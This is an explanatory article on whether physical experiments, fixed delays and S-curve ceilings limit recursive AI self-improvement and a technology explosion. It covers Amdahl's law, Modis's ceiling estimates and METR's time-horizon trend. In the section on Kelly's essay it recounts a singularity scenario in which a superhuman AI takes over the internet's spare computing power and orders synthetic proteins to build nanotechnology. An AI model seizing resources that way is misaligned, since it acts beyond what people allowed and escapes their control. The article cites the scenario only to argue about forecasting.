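# Physical experiments and S-curves as limits on self-accelerating technological progress

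## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor. Some forecasters expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid and accelerating growth in AI ability, and expect technology as a whole to speed up with it. Critics object that knowledge of the physical world comes from experiments, which take equipment, materials and time however clever the experimenter is. They also argue that seemingly exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.

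### The feedback loop

The idea of the loop comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first of these machines "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the line without the proviso. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to a quotation on organism.earth.

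Good's argument implies that machines will improve, but not how fast. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) point out in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that Good was concerned with how the explosion starts and did not try to show that improvement would go on without limit. Even if each machine is better than the last, the improvements need not come faster and faster. For that to happen, doubling the inputs to AI research has to more than double its output, as researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explain in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The next doubling then has more than twice the resources behind it and finishes sooner. If output exactly doubles, progress keeps a steady pace, and if it less than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

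AI can improve AI software, improve chip designs or, with robots, build more chips. These loops have very different delays. The Forethought researchers estimate that training a leading new model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. A software-only intelligence explosion is one that needs only the software loop, with the stock of chips staying about the same.

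Part of the loop is already running. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites OpenAI's internal measurements, which found that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. DeBardeleben notes that this ratio does not measure how much scientific progress results.

Forecasters extend their reasoning from AI to all technology because research on batteries or drugs also consists largely of intellectual work, which the number of skilled people has always limited. AI that can do this work would in effect multiply the researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the possible result a "technology explosion", a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. A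 century of progress here means the improvement that a hundred years would bring if the number of researchers kept growing at its past average rate. They also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about a version of this argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The researchers were far from agreement, and the median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct.

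### Three laws of growth

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and the dispute turns on which. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper on world population, derived three different laws of growth from one equation:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the size of the population, dN/dt is how fast it is growing, and a is the growth rate per head, births minus deaths. Growth is exponential if a stays the same as N increases, hyperbolic if a rises, and logistic if a falls in a straight line towards zero. The same holds when N stands for the level of a technology. In the examples below, the quantity starts at 100 in year 0.

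Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period, so that the doubling time is constant. With a starting value x0 and a doubling time D, the formula is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/D)

and with a doubling time of ten years it gives:

- Year 10: 200
- Year 20: 400
- Year 30: 800

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage each year, so the yearly additions get larger but the growth rate stays constant. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, which is 70 years at 1% and about 23 years at 3%. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip.

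Hyperbolic growth does speed up. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T. In its simplest form it is

x(t) = C / (T − t)

and with C = 2,000 and T = 20 years it gives:

- Year 10: 200, after a doubling that took ten years
- Year 15: 400, after a doubling that took five
- Year 17.5: 800, after a doubling that took two and a half

An accelerating feedback loop would have this shape for as long as it kept accelerating. Von Foerster and colleagues found the same shape in human population growth. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, N, going back to the time of Christ, with N = K/τ^k, where K is 1.79 × 10^11, k is 0.99 and τ is the number of years left before late 2026. They reasoned that because people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and cooperate, a larger population might make each person more productive. The fit was good, with a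 typical error of about 7%. It implies doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, has now passed. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the prediction had a margin of five and a half years either way. World population is about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), whereas the formula already gives about 17 billion for 2016. The historian Alan MacEachern says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, the formula did not account for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

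No serious forecaster expects a real quantity to reach infinity, so the failure of the date settles little by itself. The dispute is over how far a growth rate can climb before something stops it. The computer scientist Ed Felten, a sceptic, wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post, noting that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. Christiano granted that such a climb has to end, but asked whether the rate could reach 10% or 100% a year first.

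Logistic growth, the usual mathematical form of the S-curve, starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off. Its formula is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

L is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and does not pass. The date t0 is the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, which for a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling. The number k is the growth rate the quantity would have if nothing held it back. With L = 900, t0 = 30 years and k = 0.0693, which on its own would mean a doubling every ten years, the formula gives:

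- Year 10: 180
- Year 30: 450, half the ceiling
- Year 60: 800

In year 10 the exponential example reaches 200 and the logistic one reaches 180, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. By year 60 they reach 6,400 and 800. Biologists have long fitted logistic curves to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, where crowding slows growth until the population stops rising.

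### What an experiment uses

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can handle. In mathematics, perhaps very little would besides computing power, since the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive checks all fit inside a computer. Most other sciences at some point need a measurement that nobody has made, and AI cannot obtain the missing data by reasoning alone.

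Making the measurement takes equipment and materials. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, telescopes have observing schedules, and many instruments serve only one user at a time. A laboratory can synthesise only so many compounds, and a test may destroy the sample. *Clarus*, a 2026 design for linking AI research agents, also lists the working life of the equipment and the labour of the people who maintain it among the things experiments consume.

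Skilled handling is easier to overlook. Someone has to prepare the specimen, get the work through a safety review, and judge whether the instrument is working normally and the specimen is representative. DeBardeleben grants that robots can take over the handling, but a laboratory still needs people who understand how the experiment can go wrong.

The remaining input is elapsed time. A silicon crystal takes time to grow. A trial of a drug meant to protect people for five years has to follow participants for about five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that the drug works.

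Money can buy more of the other inputs, but whether it saves time depends on how much the experiments rely on each other's results. A laboratory with a thousand benches can finish a thousand independent week-long tests in one week. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the same tests take about 19 years. A step that cannot start until an earlier one has finished is called a serial step, and adding workers or machines does not shorten a chain of them. Loosemore and Goertzel illustrate this with the saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. Real research mixes serial and independent steps, and the dispute is partly about how much of it is serial.

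When one input is scarcer than the rest, it becomes the bottleneck and determines the speed of the whole process, however plentiful the others are.

### Slower, speed-limited or finished

People who say that physical reality will limit an intelligence explosion may mean that it will slow progress, cap the speed of progress, or stop progress at some level. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

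A ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. That is only about 3.6 times faster overall, so the experiments have slowed progress relative to the speedup in thinking. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes two years. Five times the old pace is then a speed limit, which holds until someone shortens the experiments or finds a way to do without some of them. Loosemore and Goertzel write that AI a thousand times more capable than a person might bring a thousand years of science in one year, assuming that the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor.

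Slowing progress can be hard to distinguish from limiting its speed. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's models, physical labour and equipment only slow progress. If their supply stays fixed, the supply of thinking has to grow about 43% faster to keep technology advancing at the same rate, but there is no maximum rate. In another, AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, until there is little left to do except wait for serial experiments. Ten million times as many researchers then raise the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to about 20%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is still slowing, strictly speaking, because adding more researchers would raise the rate a little further, but in practice it is close to a speed limit.

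A ceiling limits how far a technology can improve, however fast the research goes. A lamp, for example, cannot give out more energy as light than it takes in as electricity, so once lamps reach that point, research cannot make them more efficient. A technology can have a speed limit but no ceiling, or a ceiling that it approaches very fast. The Forethought researchers roughly estimate that better software could raise "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, about a trillionfold before it meets physical limits, which is about forty doublings. At the recent pace of about one doubling every three months, AI developers would reach that ceiling in about ten years. At about one doubling a day, the highest speed the researchers consider theoretically possible, they would reach it in about forty days.

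The objection from physical experiments mainly supports the claims about slowing and a speed limit, because slow experiments delay discoveries without making them impossible. The S-curve objection is that progress has a ceiling, and it bears on forecasts for the coming decades only if it comes with some estimate of where that ceiling lies.

Those who stress experiments, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argue that contact with the physical world will set the pace of discovery, however abundant thinking becomes. Those who stress S-curves expect the current rise in AI ability to flatten, as they believe other steep rises have. On the other side, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow progress, but still think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

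## The case that progress must wait for physical experiments

### Kelly's essay on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the argument in late 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium named after his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario that circulated among people who expected a "singularity", meaning an extremely fast intelligence explosion. In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns to design artificial proteins within hours, and orders some from online laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicts that not much will happen the next day.

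Kelly grants that people can probably build machines smarter than themselves and that such machines would speed up science, but argues that they would lack data. An AI could read every paper on how cells age and still not fully understand the process, because nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle it. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," Kelly writes. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

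Even after setup, an experiment can run no faster than the process under study. Cell metabolism is slow, so experiments on living organisms take days, months or years. Kelly expects that greatly extending human life would take many generations of such experiments, not counting any on people.

Kelly accepts that an AI will simulate the cell and run the simulation at high speed, but someone has to check it against real cells, which still work at their normal speed.

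These points are not equally strong. A missing measurement may take only an afternoon to make, and building a collider is partly a matter of money. The limit set by the pace of the thing under study is harder to avoid, but that pace varies enormously: some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, while people age over decades. Kelly also gives no figure for how much faster science would go, saying only that the physical world "will often set" the pace of innovation. That is a good argument against the prediction Kelly was disputing, a cure for ageing within a week of the first superhuman AI, but a much weaker one against a century of progress in a decade.

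### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben's October 2026 paper imagines a future in which producing one more hypothesis, analysis or computer program costs very little compared with the experiment that would test it. DeBardeleben calls this change the "scarcity inversion" and says that selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice would remain scarce.

All four come up in an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two of them.

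Selection means deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention. It happens first when agents divide their computing time among ideas, and again when a facility accepts a few of the resulting proposals. More computing does not always widen the range of ideas to choose from. DeBardeleben cites a hypothesis-generating system that Pal and colleagues ran for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it farther from its starting point. Projects that each seem plausible may also all rest on the same mistake, so DeBardeleben wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could expose it.

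Physical access means having the instruments, samples and staff that a measurement needs. Automation cannot produce a unique material on demand, and some observations cannot be made again if they are missed. Good simulations rule out poor candidates first, which makes the remaining instrument time more valuable.

Validation means working out which claims the evidence supports. An AI can write a detailed answer in seconds, but the measurements needed to support it may take weeks. Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on the same data can make the same error.

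Institutional choice is the decision to act on a result, spend more on it, or accept a risk. In the materials example, a project leader may have to choose between the candidate researchers would learn the most from and the one an urgent mission needs. AI can prepare the analysis, but a person or organization must be accountable for the outcome.

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to this list. Choosing questions and checking claims are kinds of reasoning, so AI that makes reasoning easier should make both easier too. DeBardeleben replies that both sometimes depend on things reasoning cannot supply. No model has access to a measurement nobody has made, and public authority has to come from an institution.

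The reply is sound, but it shortens the list. Once AI does the reasoning in selection and validation, those steps mostly need more measurements, which is again a problem of physical access. Institutional choice can delay research, but a government or company could speed up its approvals if it wanted to. Spending can partly relieve even the limits on physical access, since a second instrument would have let the materials programme test four candidates.

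In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expect ideas to become almost free while physical testing stays expensive, unless there is major investment in scientific infrastructure. Without that investment, they argue, generating ideas faster just moves the backlog to the laboratory.

### How much a project gains from faster thinking

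Kelly and DeBardeleben give reasons for a delay but do not calculate its size. A formula from computer design, Amdahl's law, does so for a single project. Let p be the share of elapsed time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose that the project now takes one unit of time. The part that AI cannot speed up still takes 1 − p. The rest used to take p and now takes p/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

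speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of time AI can speed up (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes half the time, making it ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster, and another tenfold improvement raises that to only about 2 times. At the other end of the table, where p is close to 1, small differences in p greatly change the limit. Someone who believes that AI can speed up 90% of the work will put the limit at 10 times, while someone who believes 99% will put it at 100 times. Few people know how the time in their own research is divided to within a few per cent.

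The share refers to elapsed time, which can differ greatly from effort or cost. An experiment that needs a technician for one hour a week but runs for two years counts as two years if the rest of the project has to wait for it.

Karthik Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, applied the formula to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, a blog post from November 2025. Duraisamy divides the obstacles to progress into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. AI mainly helps with the first two. In pure mathematics, they might make up 90% of the obstacle, which would limit the speedup to ten times. In commercial aviation, AI can help with perhaps 30%, which would limit it to about 1.4 times. Duraisamy gives no percentage for drugs and materials, but notes that an AI might design a promising drug in hours, while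 synthesising it and testing it in mice and people would still take years.

These are one researcher's guesses, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. The aviation figure also covers much more than experiments. New aircraft need factories, supply chains, retrained pilots and airlines willing to replace their fleets, so part of the delay comes after the knowledge exists.

The same arithmetic can support a different account of which part of research is slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also takes 90% of scientific work to be open to acceleration and also arrives at a maximum speedup of about ten. But its fast 90% includes running tests and screening compounds, and its slow 10% is insight, which has to come one step at a time. The paper presents this as a match for the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten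 years. A maximum speedup of ten gives ten years at best, and five years would need a maximum of twenty, or p = 0.95. The formula does not determine which part of research is slow, so anyone using it has to judge that first.

### A fixed wait inside the feedback loop

Amdahl's law compares one project before and after AI speeds up the thinking. In recursive self-improvement, the speed-up repeats as each generation of AI thinks faster than the last. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the simplest version of this idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although Chalmers notes that the laws of physics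 would prevent this.

For a smaller example, let the first generation of AI need 12 months of thinking to produce the next, and let the requirement halve every time:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Each term covers half the distance that remains to 24, so the total never passes it.

Now add three months of physical work to every generation, such as manufacturing a batch of chips, and suppose that no amount of intelligence shortens it. The steps become:

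- First generation: 15 months
- Second: 9 months
- Third: 6 months
- Fourth: 4.5 months
- Later generations: closer and closer to 3 months

With a 3-month wait in each generation, the nth generation takes 3 + 12/2^(n−1) months. The loop finishes its second generation at month 24, by which time a loop without the wait would have run through infinitely many. It finishes its twelfth at about month 60 and then completes about four a year.

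If each generation doubles the AI's ability, the doubling time falls from 15 months to about three and stays there. The three-month wait prevents an explosion but still allows steady exponential growth of about sixteenfold a year. This growth doesn't follow an S-curve, because nothing in the example makes ability level off.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a more general result. If a trip round the loop always takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, so ability cannot reach infinity by then, however much each trip adds. Growth eventually becomes linear if each trip adds a fixed amount, and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. If the gains keep growing, so that ability first doubles, then quadruples, then rises eightfold, growth stays faster than exponential even with a fixed wait. *Recursive Criticality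 of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with an equation in which improvements feed back after a delay, and likewise finds that the delay becomes limiting as research speeds up.

Ord thinks a minimum time is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it. But these fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops, such as those for training and chips, make progress too.

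### What it would take for growth to flatten

Ability levels off only if the gains from each generation shrink toward zero. Suppose the wait is still three months, but the first generation improves ability by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25%, and so on. New generations still arrive about four times a year, but the shrinking gains alone keep ability from ever exceeding about 4.8 times its starting level.

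Ord lists several possible sources of a real ceiling, including the best possible algorithm, the limits of silicon chips and a lack of training data on some subjects. Ord suggests that growth in an intelligence explosion would start as exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, become a faster exponential when the loop can get no shorter, and finally flatten near the ceiling.

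Experiments that take longer at each step have a different effect. Suppose that every generation still doubles ability, but the physical wait starts at three months and doubles each time because each experiment needs a bigger machine. The steps now take 15, 12, 15, 25.5 and almost 49 months, so the loop speeds up once and then slows down. Ability keeps rising, but in roughly a straight line, gaining about four times its starting level every year, so its percentage growth rate sinks towards zero. Someone watching that rate might call this flattening, although ability has no ceiling.

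Some real experiments have become more expensive in this way. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States doubles roughly every nine years, despite better computational design and faster screening. People call this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. One cause is that each new drug has to improve on a growing stock of existing ones. But the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so costs don't rise in every area of science.

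### Whether the slow part stays slow

The weakest point in the case is that all these calculations treat p, or the length of the wait, as fixed. The share p describes how people organise research while thinking is slow. If thinking takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, experiments' share of the total time rises from half to 91%, and researchers have good reason to use the extra thinking to reduce the time experiments take. Duraisamy concedes that the shares may shift in this way.

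*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, lists four ways to learn faster from experiments: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. No evidence supports that ratio, but Kelly also has none for the opposite view, that the number of experiments needed will stay about the same.

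*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) does put numbers on both parts of research. It estimates a potential speed-up of about 100 times for mainly cognitive tasks and about 25 times for mainly physical ones, partly on the strength of reported results from robotic laboratories. If q is how many times faster the physical part becomes, the formula changes to

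speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/q + p/s)

With half the time in each part, the project becomes 40 times faster, compared with 1.98 times when the physical half is fixed. But the factor of 25 applies to carrying out experiments, and part of the physical time may be pure waiting, as in a trial that has to follow patients for years. If a tenth of the physical half cannot be shortened at all, the project's speed-up drops from 40 to about 14. So even a small fixed part matters, though the project still speeds up far more than it would if the whole physical half were fixed.

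The same question applies to the wait inside the feedback loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion, considered a civilisation that runs on its own ever faster computers. Yudkowsky wrote that if the speed of its sensors and robotic hands holds it back, the thing to forecast is how quickly research improves them. If each generation in the example above cuts the three-month wait by 10%, the waits add up to 30 months and infinitely many generations fit into 54 months, so the explosion still happens, but later than it would without the waits.

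That result requires the wait to shrink towards zero fast enough. Waits of 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, and so on (3 divided by the number of the generation), also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. If Ord is right that there is always some minimum wait, the mathematical explosion never happens. The length of that minimum then matters more than its existence. With a minimum of one week instead of three months, ability in the example would eventually double about once a week.

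Researchers have closely examined one such wait, the time it takes to train a new AI model. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought points out that developers could spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter training instead of smarter models. In its central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times if models must be retrained, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The delay is larger if training still takes 100 days when AI takes over the research. In one such simulation, the intelligence explosion takes about 16 months instead of five months. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and the result assumes that developers can speed up training by spreading it over many chips.

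Training is a favourable case for those who expect an explosion, because it is a computation that better software can shorten. Software cannot directly speed up a cell culture or a drug trial. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier real-world feedback, and that there is no direct evidence yet of how much time-consuming processes could hold progress back.

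## The S-curve objection and whether flattening can be predicted

The S-curve objection is that ability eventually stops growing, whereas a fixed delay in the feedback loop only limits how fast it grows.

### Modis's argument that the ceiling is near

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made one of the most detailed versions of this argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). It responds to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends exponential trends in computing to about 2045, when he predicts people will greatly increase their intelligence by merging with their machines.

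Modis starts from the equation behind the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the level x nears the ceiling L (k is again the growth rate without any limit):

dx/dt = k · x · (1 − x/L)

Modis finds this pattern in animal populations, epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products, and concludes that every natural process that seems exponential will turn out to be an S-curve.

Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends end eventually, but puts the end so far off that it hardly matters. Modis, by contrast, estimates how close the ceiling is. Kurzweil writes of a "knee", where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards. Modis points out that exponentials have no such point, since the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. But "knee" can also mean the time when a growing technology starts to affect society seriously, and Modis tries to work out where on the S-curve this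 falls.

It cannot be much above 13% of the ceiling, because there the matching exponential is already 15% higher than the S-curve, and Modis thinks nobody could still confuse the two. The ceiling is then at least seven times the level at the knee. Nor can it be below about 10%, Modis argues, because growth at that stage is too slight to matter, like a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. The ceiling is then at most about ten times the level at the knee. Three historical cases give similar figures:

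- **US oil.** By the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, the total amount of oil produced was 7% of its ceiling, which left a factor of 14.
- **Transistors per chip.** In 2012 the number was about 12.5% of its ceiling, which left a factor of 8.
- **World population.** In 1850 it was 8% of its ceiling, which left a factor of about 12.

Modis concludes that growth of this size "would fall short of becoming alarming". A factor of ten is little more than three doublings, so the figure would nearly settle the matter if it were right.

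### What the factor of ten assumes

The estimate's minimum is better founded than its maximum. If growth still looks exponential, the current level is probably below 13% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is more than seven times higher. The maximum comes entirely from the rule that nothing below a tenth of its final size can matter much to society, which is a judgement about social impact and does not follow from the mathematics of S-curves.

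Nobody can check the rule without already knowing the ceiling. For transistors, Modis took the ceiling from a remark by Gordon Moore, who expected three more generations of chips. Three doublings make a factor of eight, so the 12.5% figure comes from Moore's expectation and is not separate evidence for the rule.

The population example is worse for the argument. Modis also fits an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, plus or minus up to 75%. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3% of that ceiling. (The chapter gives 23%, which does not match its own ceiling.) Population growth had already changed society a great deal by then, so the rule fails by a wide margin.

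In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another takes over when it runs out, and that broad measures such as calculations per second per dollar keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that computing could still improve a trillionfold or more before it met physical limits. Modis had already objected that a series of small S-curves adds up to a larger one, which has its own ceiling. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves, but the total number was fixed. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects endless growth, but it means forecasters must estimate the ceiling of the larger curve, which is harder than estimating the ceiling of any single technology.

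The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Without an answer, we can conclude little from even a correct estimate of where progress will level off, because another tenfold improvement might be far too little or more than enough.

Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. In the late 1980s, when other predictions for AIDS in the United States ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, Modis fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. It did so by about 1995, then declined as treatment improved. But Modis also declared the internet boom over, and expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, with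 a lull before any new wave of growth. More than two thirds of the world's population is now online.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Both forecasts used the same method, and the formula for the logistic curve explains why that method is unreliable early on. Let E be the matching exponential, the one that the S-curve follows more and more closely the further back in time one looks. The two are related by

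1/x = 1/E + 1/L

Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives

(E − x)/E = x/L

The left side is how far the S-curve falls short of its matching exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. They are always equal. (Modis expresses the gap as a percentage of the S-curve instead, which is why 13% of the ceiling goes with a 15% gap in the chapter.)

Suppose a technology stands at level 1 today and has been doubling every four months. For each of four possible ceilings, the table shows how large the gap is and how long the technology would take to reach the inflection point.

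| Ceiling | Gap at level 1 | Time to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 13 months |
| 100 | 1% | 27 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40 months |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 53 months |

A forecaster would have to measure the level to better than 1% to tell a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 10,000. Even that would not be enough, because the forecaster also has to estimate the matching exponential's starting level and growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate can hide most of the gap. Von Foerster and colleagues' population formula, which is considered a good fit, had a typical error of about 7%.

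The table also shows why growth that still looks exponential is only weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. In this example, a technology at 1% of its ceiling shows almost no sign of slowing, yet it is little more than two years from the inflection point.

### METR's trend in AI time horizons

AI research has supplied a public test of whether flattening can be predicted. Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so scores must flatten near 100% whether or not the models keep improving. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure with no maximum and chose the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do it, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

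To calculate the time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and GPT-5 usually worked for much less time than that.

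In March 2025 METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. An exponential with a doubling time of about seven months fitted the data since 2019 very well, and much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR decided against a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

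The errors in these measurements are far larger than 1%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also change the estimates. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the estimated 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

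The rate of growth is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. One bias remains untested. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

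A 10% uncertainty is small for most purposes but large for predicting when growth will flatten, because when a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth.

### A refit that found a plateau

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

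The paper also offers an explanation. Ordinary language models, it suggests, improved exponentially while developers could keep making them bigger and training them on more data, and slowed when this became too expensive. By then developers had begun training models to reason through a problem step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Reasoning multiplied what the underlying model could do, so the total kept rising:

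horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. In the fitted curves, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another advance as large as reasoning.

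Ge and colleagues prove that if several equally steep S-curves have evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows roughly exponentially at first, keeps growing through the middle period and levels off after the last inflection point. But the growth rate falls in steps. With two curves, the product first grows at their combined rate, then at half that rate once the first has flattened, and hardly at all once the second has too. For growth to stay exponential for a long time without slowing, later curves must be steeper than earlier ones, or new ones must arrive faster.

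The paper compares five models by mean squared error, the average squared difference between each model's horizons and METR's estimates, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Product of S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Product of exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve appears to fit much better, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair. They fitted that curve by minimising this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curves also have more adjustable parameters, and the comparison tests every model on the data used to fit it.

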